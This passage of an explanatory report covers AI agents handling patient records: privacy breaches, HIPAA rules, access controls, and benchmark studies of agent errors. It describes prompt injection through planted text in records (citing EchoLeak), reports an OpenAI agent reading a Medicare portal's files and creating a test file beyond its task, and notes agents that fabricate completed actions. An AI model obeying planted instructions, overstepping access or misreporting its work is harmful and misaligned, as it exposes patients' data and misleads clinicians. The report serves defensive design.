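The email was addressed to 65 people, the figure news reports usually give, but the number who received it is less certain. Fifty-three told the hospital that they had either deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner twelve weeks after the meeting. The same day, it wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

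The hospital then blocked AI scribes such as Otter.ai on its own network and revised its training and policy. The network block would probably not have prevented this breach, because the account belonged to someone outside the hospital. The commissioner recommended a more relevant measure, which is that every online meeting about patients have a "lobby" where the host must admit each participant by hand. This works only if the host checks the list, but it works even if the hospital doesn't know which tools people have installed at home.

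The commissioner also recommended that the hospital remove the email from the hospital accounts of the 12 recipients who had not confirmed deleting it, and follow up on any copies in outside accounts. Deleting the emails would not remove Otter.ai's copy of the patients' information, so the commissioner told the hospital to ask the company directly to delete it. A vendor can be the wrong recipient even if no one else sees the data, because neither the patients nor the hospital agreed to let it keep the data.

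### Instructions hidden in the record

An LLM receives its developer's instructions and the patient's record as one stream of text. Developers train it to follow instructions, and nothing reliably marks the record as material that it should read but not obey. In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in a document so that the model treats it as a command. The person using the system may never see that text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a blurring of the boundary between data and instructions.

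A patient's record can include messages from the patient, letters from other clinics, and forms that staff scan in, so an AI agent that reads it is reading text from people the clinic has not vetted. Someone could plant text there to manipulate the agent, and the possible damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it only summarises the record for a doctor, the planted text might make it leave out a warning. If it can also send email, it might disclose the record, and if it can place orders, it might change the patient's dose.

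A doctor's supervision doesn't remove the privacy risk. Bettelheim reports experts' concern that an outsider could take over a supervised agent and make it look up sensitive information. The doctor might check the final order carefully and still not know that the agent had also opened other patients' charts.

Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a user's email and documents. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. The example shows that the attack can work against a widely used product, but not how often it would succeed against a clinical one. The outside testers in Utah also found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's system.

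### The Australian Medicare portal

An agent may also get into files without permission. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent did this on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was not a clinical system. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use, with no individual claims or medical histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

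The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then read parts of the Medicare portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file there, without an account or password.

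OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency that runs Medicare until 10 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. For hospitals, the case is mainly a warning about relying on instructions to limit what an agent does, since this agent's task did not call for breaking into anything. A limit on access is dependable only if the server that holds the data enforces it.

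### When the system sees too little

A cautious clinic might respond to these risks by showing its renewal agent as little of the record as possible, but that can also hurt Ruth. Suppose she went to an emergency department last month with swollen lips, and the doctor there recorded an allergy to lisinopril. This kind of swelling can begin after years of taking the drug, and it can block the airway. Ruth misunderstood the advice to stop the tablets and asks for more. An agent with access only to her dispensing history would see six years of regular refills and no sign of a problem. It could ask her about allergies, but her safety would then depend on her answer, and she has already misunderstood what she was told.

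An AI system can also mistake missing information for a sign that nothing is wrong. A program that requests allergy records it is not permitted to see may receive an error message or an empty list, depending on how the clinic sets up its server. A careless developer could write the program to treat the empty list as "no known allergies". The agent should therefore record whether it was able to check for allergies, and pass the request to a doctor if it was not.

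The table compares three ways to set the renewal agent's read access. In each case, Ruth has the new allergy and has also told a nurse at another clinic that she feels faint when she stands up.

| What the agent may read | What it cannot see | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Dispensing history | Her allergy, her potassium result and the fainting | Her medicines |
| Dispensing history, allergies, blood pressure, and kidney and potassium results | The fainting, which appears only in the nurse's note | A larger but still limited set of health data |
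| The whole record, including outside notes | Only what nobody recorded or sent | Everything, including notes about unrelated matters such as a bereavement |

The second option seems the best starting point because it catches the most dangerous problem with a modest loss of privacy. It works because allergies and laboratory results are structured data, which a clinic can release by type. Notes are harder to divide because the same page may mention both the fainting and the bereavement, and software would have to read the page to find out which part matters. Even under the third option, which lets the agent read about the fainting, the agent could still overlook it.

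The choice also depends on who makes the decision. At A2, a doctor who notices a gap can open the chart before approving the order. At A3 nobody does this, so the agent needs to see more. But a manipulated agent can also do the most harm at A3, because its orders take effect without approval. One option is to let the agent read fairly widely about Ruth but do very little with what it reads. For example, it could be allowed to renew the same drug at the same dose, but have no way to email anyone or open another patient's chart.

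### What HIPAA requires

US privacy law leaves much of this choice to the clinic. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its Privacy Rule bind health insurers, most healthcare providers, and the companies that handle patient data for them, called business associates. Before an AI vendor processes a clinic's records, the two must sign a business associate agreement that limits what the vendor may do with the data and requires it to report breaches. If a doctor pastes Ruth's identifiable notes into a chatbot whose maker has not signed such an agreement, the clinic has generally disclosed them unlawfully, even if nobody at the company reads them.

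The "minimum necessary" rule requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the information they need for a given purpose. A billing agent may need the date of Ruth's visit and her diagnosis codes, but it doesn't need ten years of notes.

Treatment is the main exception. The rule doesn't apply when a provider requests information to treat a patient, or when someone discloses information to a provider for that purpose. A hospital can therefore send Ruth's doctor her full record without first working out which pages he needs. This makes sense because he may not know which old result matters until he sees it.

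The exception covers requests and disclosures but not a clinic's internal use of its own records. The clinic must still decide which groups of staff need which categories of information. Federal guidance allows a policy that opens the entire record to the doctors and nurses treating a patient. Because the rule is about groups of staff, it is unclear how it applies to an AI agent. A clinic could reasonably argue that a renewal agent supports treatment and may see the whole chart, though that would not make the agent any harder to manipulate. A vendor that wanted to train its own models on Ruth's record could not make the same argument, because that isn't treatment.

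### Records that patients connect to chatbots

Ruth may also connect her record to a consumer chatbot, perhaps to ask what her potassium result means. HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records, and many EHRs can send the data through FHIR to an app the patient chooses. The clinic must still protect its own copy, but HIPAA usually doesn't cover the copy that the chatbot company receives at Ruth's request, unless the company is working on behalf of her clinic or insurer.

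Other laws still apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises or treats consumers unfairly. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about a breach, which can include sharing their data without permission. The rule covers a chatbot only if the product counts as a "personal health record", roughly an electronic record that can draw health data from several sources and is managed by or mainly for the user. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting health data beyond what they need for a service the consumer requested, and it lets consumers sue.

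Much of the rest depends on the company's terms, such as whether it trains models on Ruth's record and how long it keeps a deleted conversation. The same chatbot can therefore hold the same potassium result under different rules, depending on who uploaded it. Ruth has a right to upload it herself, but if her doctor uploads it with her name attached and without a business associate agreement, he has probably caused a breach.

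### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most useful control is to tie access to one task and one patient. SMART on FHIR, a standard for authorising health apps, lets a server issue a token, a temporary key that can be limited to one patient and to the types of data the program may read or write. When Ruth asks for a renewal, the clinic's server could issue a token for her allergies, medicines and relevant results. If hidden instructions then led the agent to request her neighbour's chart, the server would refuse. Writing "look only at Ruth's chart" in the agent's prompt would offer much less protection, because the hidden instructions might override it.

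Some tasks require access to many patients' records. Stanford's screening tool for hospice care, for example, has to search them to find patients who might be suitable. A clinic can't restrict such a tool to one patient's records, but it can limit the types of data the tool can read and withhold write access.

The token should also expire soon after the task ends. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that health systems should consider a "moat of credentials" that lets an agent perform a task only for a specified time. Imprivata sells a product that, according to HIT Consultant, gives agents short-lived tokens instead of permanent passwords, restricts them to the data each task requires, and logs every action. This is the vendor's description, not an independent test, but the principle is sound. In Ontario, the old invitation had no expiry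 date and still gave access to the meeting fifteen months after the doctor had left.

Read and write rights should be separate, and each should be as narrow as the task allows. A summarising tool needs no write access. The renewal agent needs permission to save drafts at A2 and to send one kind of order at A3. The server can compare each order with the existing prescription and reject any change of drug or dose, whatever the agent has read. This prevents a manipulated agent from inventing a new dose, but it would not stop every bad renewal, since the existing dose may be wrong for Ruth.

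The clinic needs a log of everything the agent opens or changes, including which patient it concerned, when it happened and who requested it. HIPAA's Security Rule already requires organisations to give each user a unique identity and to have a way to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The agent should have its own identity, because if it uses a doctor's login, the log will attribute its actions to the doctor. Qi and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering. They also advise removing personal details where necessary, because a detailed log can become a second store of patient information.

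Logs help prevent harm only if someone checks them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old agent runs almost two months after it happened, and the Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed it. A clinic could set an alert for when its renewal agent opens more charts in a day than there were requests, and let someone on duty cut off the agent's access. This may be hardest for rural hospitals, which Bettelheim describes as especially vulnerable, with tight budgets and overworked staff, and perhaps most in need of AI's help.

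## How do AI systems misread a patient's record?

An agent with exactly the access it needs can still misread a patient's record. To handle Ruth's lisinopril renewal, it has to find her potassium results, pick the latest one, compare it with a limit, decide what to do, place or withhold the order, and document what it did. It can make a mistake at any of these steps. An early mistake is often the hardest to spot, because every later step may follow correctly from the wrong fact.

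Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers load records into a test copy of an EHR, give an agent a task, and compare the result with what clinicians consider correct. Since no order reaches a real pharmacy, the agent can act without anyone's approval.

### One hundred questions for a specialist

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and writes back with advice. The AI agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create prescriptions, other orders, appointments or messages, and one saves a document. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The records come from real patients, but the researchers replaced the names and altered dates and values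 to protect privacy.

Each task has about seven checkpoints, such as finding a particular laboratory result or ordering the right drug at the right dose. The agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest from April 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%, and the best open-source model reached 18.7%.

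GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. In three attempts at each task, it completed about 57% of the tasks at least once but only 28% every time. So on roughly three tasks in ten, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same record. A clinic would normally run the agent once per patient and would not know whether that attempt had succeeded.

Liu and colleagues closely examined the two leading models and found that most of their reasoning failures were omissions. The agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions were rare, so a failed task is not necessarily a dangerous one. Averaged over all 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19% actions, 18% documentation and 12% data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck, but these shares also depend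 on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contain, so they don't show by themselves which step agents perform worst.

### The wrong kind of adrenal insufficiency

One published run contains errors in all four categories. It is unusual because the agent's conclusion was plainly wrong, but it is useful because readers can see each step.

The patient is a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, so she makes too little cortisol, a hormone that helps the body maintain blood pressure and cope with illness. She takes hydrocortisone to replace it. She has written to her clinic about tiredness, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and poor appetite. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, plays her hormone specialist. It has to work out which kind of adrenal insufficiency she has, judge whether her hydrocortisone dose is adequate, and write a plan.

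The type of adrenal insufficiency matters because it affects whether the patient still makes aldosterone, another adrenal hormone, which causes the kidneys to keep sodium and water and get rid of potassium. In primary adrenal insufficiency, or Addison's disease, the adrenal glands have failed, and patients usually lack both cortisol and aldosterone. In secondary adrenal insufficiency, the glands still work, but the pituitary gland at the base of the brain no longer signals them to make cortisol. These patients still make aldosterone because it depends mainly on a different signal, which starts with an enzyme called renin.

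This woman has secondary adrenal insufficiency. Her coded problem list contains only "Adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", but a note of a phone call on 2 June 2022 gives the type and attributes the condition to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids, both of which can suppress the pituitary's signal. The agent retrieved this note and commented that it was "very informative", but its plan then described her condition as most consistent with Addison's disease.

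The plan's argument is plausible, which makes the error harder to catch. The agent cited findings that fit Addison's disease: her high renin, a sodium level near the bottom of the normal range, a potassium level near the top, and an underactive thyroid, which can accompany the disease. But it had also retrieved an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which is not low, whereas aldosterone is normally low in Addison's disease. She was taking valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that can itself raise renin and potassium. The agent's published list of evidence omits both the aldosterone level and the valsartan.

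The plan therefore recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that acts like aldosterone and that patients with Addison's disease usually need. But this woman already makes aldosterone, and one of her recent blood-pressure readings was 164/86. The drug could make her retain salt and water, raise her blood pressure further and overload her circulation. It could also lower her potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm.

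| Category | The agent's error |
|---|---|
| Data retrieval | It found the coded diagnosis of adrenal insufficiency but left it out of its output |
| Clinical reasoning | It took secondary adrenal insufficiency for primary, and recommended fludrocortisone |
| Action execution | It named a referral to a heart specialist in the plan but did not create the referral in the EHR |
| Documentation | It wrote the wrong diagnosis into the final plan |

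The referral is the least certain of the four. Liu and colleagues describe it as urgent, but in the printed part of the plan the agent would refer her only if her blood pressure stayed poorly controlled after four to six weeks. If that was the whole recommendation, the agent was right not to place the order yet. The reasoning error led to the documentation error, so the run contains fewer separate mistakes than the table suggests. Still, anyone who later relied on that plan would start from the wrong diagnosis.

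### Missing and outdated values

The agent in this run also had two smaller problems with its searches. It limited its first request for the woman's diagnoses to 20 entries, but a later request returned 47. If it had stopped after the first list, it would have missed more than half of her diagnoses. Its search for the diagnosis code E27.4 also returned nothing, although the record contained E27.40, presumably because the search required an exact match. This did no harm because the agent had already seen the diagnosis.

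*ART* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) classifies errors of this kind that agents made on MedAgentBench, an earlier Stanford benchmark of 300 mostly single-step tasks in a simulated EHR. Some agents reported that there was no recent potassium result when the record contained one, probably because of a faulty date filter or an incomplete query. Others returned an old value because they had not asked the server to sort results by date.

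Suppose Ruth's potassium was 4.4 two years ago, which is normal, and 5.8 last month, which is too high to renew lisinopril without a doctor's review. If the server lists the oldest result first and the agent reads the top entry, it will correctly judge that 4.4 is safe and renew the tablets. Her doctor would see a sensible explanation with a real number from her record, and would have to check the date to find the mistake.

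Mantravadi and colleagues then wrote 600 new tasks to test for these weaknesses and gave them to two 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini found the right value in 42.5% of retrieval tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 54.5%. After the researchers added an explicit instruction to sort by date, both scored 100%. These models are now several generations old, and the researchers call their results "projected", which leaves it unclear whether the models attempted every task. But since one added instruction could fix the retrieval failures, they probably had more to do with how the researchers set up the search than with medical knowledge.

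Checking a whole record seems harder than finding one value in it. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) contains tasks with medical images, written notes and structured EHR data. In one task, the agent receives a patient's series of chest X-rays and has to correct corrupted findings in a draft report. Agents did comparatively well at making predictions from EHR data, but worse at exhaustive checks of data quality and exact interpretation of CT and MRI scans.

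### Wrong time windows and misapplied thresholds

An agent may find the right results and still combine them wrongly. Doctors often need an average or a trend, such as a patient's mean glucose over the past 24 hours, before they adjust insulin. Suppose the readings in that period are 180, 240 and 210 mg/dL, and a reading taken an hour before it began was 90. The correct average is 210. If the agent includes the earlier reading, it gets 180, and a doctor who relies on that figure may give too little insulin.

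Mantravadi and colleagues found such errors even when the agent had retrieved the correct records. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64% of the 24-hour averages right and GPT-4o-mini got 28%. Newer models may do much better, but a clinic has little reason to depend on them for this, because ordinary software can reliably filter results by time and average them, then pass the answer to the LLM.

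Thresholds are harder to delegate to simple software because the right limit can depend on the patient. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL, for example, is normal for most women but low for most men. In the *ART* tasks, an agent had to find a value, decide whether it was abnormal for the patient's age and sex, and order treatment only if it was. The two models succeeded in 32% and 38% of these tasks.

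One example in that paper also shows how a benchmark can be wrong. Mantravadi and colleagues report nine potassium tasks in which agents classed values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL as "not low" when the answer key called for treatment. American laboratories report potassium in a different unit, with a normal range of about 3.5 to 5. The figures look more like magnesium values, for which 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL is usually normal, so the agents may have been right.

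AI systems can also get written rules wrong. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, tested agents on 75 simulated cases of insurance and care-management work, with a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow. They distinguish between misreading a rule and misapplying one. For example, Ruth's potassium result is 14 months old, and her clinic's limit is 12 months. An agent that thinks the limit is 24 months has misread the rule, while one that reads the rule correctly but treats her result as recent has misapplied it. Either error leads to the same unsafe renewal, but clearer wording could help only with misreading.

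In χ-Bench, misread rules accounted for 13.2% of failed runs. Errors of medical or procedural judgement, which include misapplied criteria, were the largest group at 35.4%.

### Early explanations that persist

In intensive care, new information arrives every few minutes, and an explanation that was right on Monday may be wrong by Thursday. Doctors call it "anchoring" when someone stays with a first explanation despite later evidence against it. AI agents can do something similar, particularly if they store their own conclusions and reuse them.

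In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) replayed 94 intensive-care stays from a database of real hospital records. At chosen half-hours, the AI agent sees the record up to that moment and must judge whether the patient is improving, name the acute problems, and recommend up to five actions. Senior intensive-care doctors labelled 930 of these half-hours with knowledge of the entire stay. They also marked "red flags", actions that a reasonable doctor might consider but that would endanger this particular patient.

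The researchers built an agent, ICU-Evo, that keeps a structured memory of recent data, trends, critical events, summaries and hypotheses about the patient. They compared it with a simpler agent that sees the current half-hour and the five most similar earlier ones. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the simpler agent's recommendations included a correct action in 48% of half-hours, compared with 68% for ICU-Evo. But a larger share of ICU-Evo's recommended actions were harmful, meaning that they matched a red flag (47.3%, compared with 23.4% for the simpler agent).

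In one case, a 55-year-old woman had severe bleeding around the brain, and the pressure inside her skull kept rising. Doctors can lower this pressure with mannitol or concentrated salt solution, which draw water out of the brain by making the blood more concentrated. ICU-Evo had stored the hypothesis that she would have sudden pressure crises and need such treatment early and aggressively. On day eight it recommended the treatment again, although her blood was already far too concentrated, with a sodium level of 155, and the doctors had marked further routine doses as dangerous. Its memory of trends contained no sodium values for that half-hour, so nothing there counted against the stored hypothesis.

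Shen and colleagues found that agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and recommend the full treatment package before ruling out reasons to withhold it. When the researchers removed the stored hypotheses from a version running on another model, Qwen3-235B, the share of half-hours with a correct action rose from 53% to 60%, which suggests that the hypotheses had been misleading that agent.

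Their example of anchoring is less convincing. The patient had a heart defect that let blood bypass the lungs, so an oxygen level of 85 to 93% was normal. The doctors had marked raising it above 95% as a red flag. ICU-Evo recommended continuing oxygen with a target of 88 to 92% and avoiding excess oxygen. The scoring software, which compares the wording of recommendations and red flags, counted this as harmful. The doctors advised giving oxygen only if the level fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms, so the recommendation was probably unnecessary, but it wasn't the action they had prohibited.

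The 0.473 figure is also doubtful. The five largest disease groups make up about 82% of the stays, and in each of them the same agent's harmful rate was between 0.104 and 0.182. Even if every recommendation in the remaining stays had been harmful, the overall rate would be only about 0.30. On a larger set of 11,862 half-hours, which an LLM labelled, the rate was slightly lower for ICU-Evo (0.090) than for the simpler agent (0.096). A more thorough agent may well recommend more harmful actions along with more correct ones, but these results don't establish how many more.

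The test is also harsh because it judges the models with hindsight. Given the record of the full stay, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.987 out of 1 for matching the doctors' judgements of whether patients were improving. It scored 0.365 as the model inside ICU-Evo, which has only past data. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the way agents integrate evidence over time, but part of it must come from missing information that a doctor at the bedside would also lack. When the doctors reviewed 2,196 recorded actions by hospital staff during these stays, they rated 5.2% as potentially harmful.

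### Orders that exist only in the text

An agent can reach the right decision and fail to carry it out. In the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found that the most common action error was writing the correct action in the note but never creating the order.

Suppose the agent writes "repeat potassium test ordered" in Ruth's chart without ordering it. Her doctor reads the note and assumes the test is under way. The laboratory has received no request, so it has no reason to contact her, and nobody notices that a result is missing. The note is worse than no note, because it removes the doctor's reason to order the test himself. A simple program could catch this by comparing the orders named in a note with those in the EHR.

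In χ-Bench, 23.3% of failed runs ended without a required final action, such as submitting a request to an insurer. Success fell to about 4% when Chen and colleagues gave two agents all 25 cases of one type in a single session. The agents opened many cases, saved partial work and finished few. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. A clinic that has one agent work through a morning's messages in a single session may therefore get worse results than if it gave the agent each message separately.

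An agent may also tell the patient that it has done something it hasn't. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon Health AI, 2026) tested ten models for this with 1,200 simulated patients, who asked for appointments, prescriptions and advice. A panel of LLMs evaluated the agents and could see their tool calls as well as their replies, so it could check whether an agent had booked an appointment or merely claimed to. The weakest models often failed on clinical safety and on carrying out tasks accurately, partly because they fabricated actions. The strongest failed in 1 to 3% of cases, with errors that included relying on tool results without checking them and leaving out crisis contacts in an emergency.

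Even 1% matters if a service has thousands of conversations a day, although the researchers deliberately included more complicated cases than a clinic would normally see. The agents failed more often at triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care, where pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. If Ruth asked for an appointment next week because she felt faint, the agent might book it correctly without asking whether she had collapsed.

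Fabrication was the main cause of only 0.8% of failed runs in χ-Bench. It looks far more common in Stanford's ChatEHR summaries, but the Stanford team counted every fabrication, while χ-Bench assigned each failed run to one main category. A χ-Bench run could contain a fabricated detail and still be assigned to another category, or pass.

### Why one test gives 28% and another 89%

A study published in *Nature* in June 2026 reported a much higher score than these. MIRA, an AI system, reached the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 simulated emergency cases. On the 311 cases used to compare it with physicians, it scored 87.8% and outperformed them.

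| Test | What the system has to do | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Look up values, compute averages, apply thresholds | An exact match with the answer key | 100% on look-ups, 64% on averages, 38% on thresholds |
| PhysicianBench | Answer a specialist question, place orders and write a plan | Passing every checkpoint | 46.3% |
| RealICU | Advise on intensive care as the record changes | Agreement with doctors who know the whole stay | A correct action in 68% of half-hours |
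| χ-Bench | Take an insurance or care-management case to its end | Passing automatic checks and an LLM's review | 28.0% |
| PatientAgentBench | Help a simulated patient in conversation | Ratings by a panel of LLMs | 4.25 out of 5 overall |
| MIRA | Diagnose simulated emergency cases | The correct diagnosis | 88.9% |

Much of the difference comes from how many things a system has to get right in each task. PhysicianBench has an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task. If an agent passed each checkpoint 88.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 0.889^6.7 of the tasks, or about 45%, which is close to GPT-5.5's actual score. The match is partly luck, because real errors aren't independent: a wrong diagnosis also leads to errors in the plan and the note. Still, a system that gets each step right about 90% of the time can fail more than half of its tasks.

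MIRA's cases also covered only eight diagnoses. Random guessing among eight equally common diagnoses would be right one time in eight, so 88.9% is far better than chance. In ordinary practice, though, a patient with stomach pain may have any of hundreds of conditions, two of them together, or nothing that needs treatment. A doctor has to notice when none of the usual explanations fits, and a test in which one of eight diagnoses is always correct can't measure that skill. The comparison with physicians is also limited, because in a simulation they can't examine the patient or see how ill she looks. MIRA's result is good evidence that an AI system can distinguish among a known set of emergencies in a simulation. We can learn little from it about whether the system would then choose a safe dose, place the order and arrange the follow-up.

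An agent's score can also depend on which model judges its work. The best agent in χ-Bench scored 28.0% when a Claude model judged its output and 21.8% when Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2 judge the same output. The software around a model affects its score too. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 32.0% of the cases that involved reviewing requests for an insurer, but in 17.3% after the researchers removed the part of the handbook that described the work.

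The ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-5.5 scored almost 15 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on PhysicianBench but 7 points lower on χ-Bench. A hospital can't assume that the model with the highest score on one benchmark will also do best at another clinical task.

These scores also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, completed 27.7% of the PhysicianBench tasks, and GPT-5.5, released a month later, completed 46.3%. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6 on both PhysicianBench and χ-Bench, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Because the newest models in both tests date from about April 2026, the results are not a reliable guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Liu and colleagues have published their test environment and scoring software, so a hospital considering a newer model can run the same 100 tasks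 itself.

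## How does one error spread through a record and a course of care?

A misread result may affect only one decision. But if it enters the record, clinicians and software will reuse it. For example, a nurse copies a mistaken diagnosis from a note into the problem list (the running list of a patient's conditions), an LLM copies it from the list into a summary, and another program sends a letter or prepares an order based on it. This is called error propagation. Each copy makes the diagnosis look better supported, although nobody has checked it again.

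Suppose the nurse who hears about Ruth's faintness uses an AI scribe, and Ruth also mentions that her sister has diabetes. The scribe's draft lists the diabetes as Ruth's and leaves out the faintness, and the nurse signs it.

| Stage | The added error: diabetes | The omission: faintness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Lists diabetes among Ruth's conditions | Contains nothing about faintness |
| Problem list and summary | Staff add diabetes to the list, and an LLM repeats it in a summary | The summary describes her blood-pressure treatment as going well |
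| Order or message | A screening service invites her for a diabetic eye examination | The renewal agent sends the same dose |
| The next doctor | Finds diabetes in several places | Finds no reason to ask about faintness |

Because the mistaken diabetes diagnosis appears in the record, Ruth may object when the invitation arrives, and a doctor may wonder why she has never had a high blood-sugar result. Her faintness is missing from the record, so the next doctor would have to ask about it unprompted.

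### The London patient who did not have diabetes

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reviewed his records and found that the diagnosis came from a summary marked "generated by Annie AI". Annie is a tool from Anima Health that helps general practices process incoming documents.

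The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about the time of the entry. The entry omitted the tonsillitis and instead listed chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and several medicines with their doses. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as 456 Care Road in "Health City". The address looks like text from a sample letter, so the tool may have produced a fictional case instead of misreading a real one. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

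Matthew Noble, a doctor who replied for the National Health Service (NHS), called it a "one-off case of human error". He said a staff member who summarises documents spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He added that the software only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person reviews every document before filing it.

The software first produced false diagnoses, and a person then filed them. Noble's explanation covers only the second error. If he is right, the reviewer noticed the problem and started correcting the draft, but then saved the uncorrected version. The software apparently allowed this, and a better design could have prevented it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That seems fair, since each bad draft is another that busy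 staff might file by mistake.

The screening invitation presumably followed from the false entry, though nobody has confirmed the link. The error was discovered partly by luck, because the man already had a routine blood test booked for the next day. The nurse there questioned the diagnosis and looked through his history with him. The false angina could have mattered more than the diabetes if he had later gone to an emergency department with chest pain.

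An error as small as one missing word can also create a false diagnosis. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. A patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told of a condition the test had ruled out. Healthwatch says patients are often the ones who notice such errors.

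### How often errors enter scribe notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 volunteer doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They were asked to rate drafts from their own visits and assessed 356, usually on the same day. The doctors found omissions in 18% of these drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and details from the conversation that the scribe had got wrong or should have left out in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

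The doctors also rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error they considered serious, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Omissions were more common than fabrications but less often serious. Of the 64 drafts with omissions, 7 had a serious one, compared with 9 of the 41 drafts with fabrications. The doctors may have overlooked some omissions, though, because they had to remember the visit to notice what was missing.

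Doctors can correct these drafts before signing them, but in a separate sample of 960 notes, they changed nothing in 14.9%, according to the vendor's figures. If serious errors were equally common in the unedited notes, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error (0.053 × 0.149). The true number could be lower, because doctors may have left some notes unedited after reading them and finding nothing wrong. The total number of signed notes with serious errors could be higher, because a doctor can edit one sentence and miss an error in the next.

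Ontario's government tested the AI notetakers on its approved list. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), all 20 vendors had at least one problem, more than half recorded incorrect medical information, and 45% fabricated something. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated conversations. The percentages are shares of vendors, so one invented detail across two notes would be enough to count a vendor towards the 45%.

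Critics also call the Ontario tests outdated. Will Falk, a consultant, objects that the evaluation took place several years ago and that newer systems are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The C.D. Howe Institute gives a later date, saying the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. Even if the later date is right, current products may do better.

Error rates look much lower per sentence than per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in LLM-written notes. They found fabrications in 1.47% of sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the fabrications significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. If fabrications were spread evenly, a 20-sentence note would contain at least one about 26% of the time (1 − 0.9853^20).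 A tool advertised as "98.5% accurate" could therefore fabricate something in about one note in four.

### How an omission becomes a false statement

An AI scribe can also record a gap in a conversation as a finding. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, and the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. Two commercial scribes processed the recordings. One carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 12.

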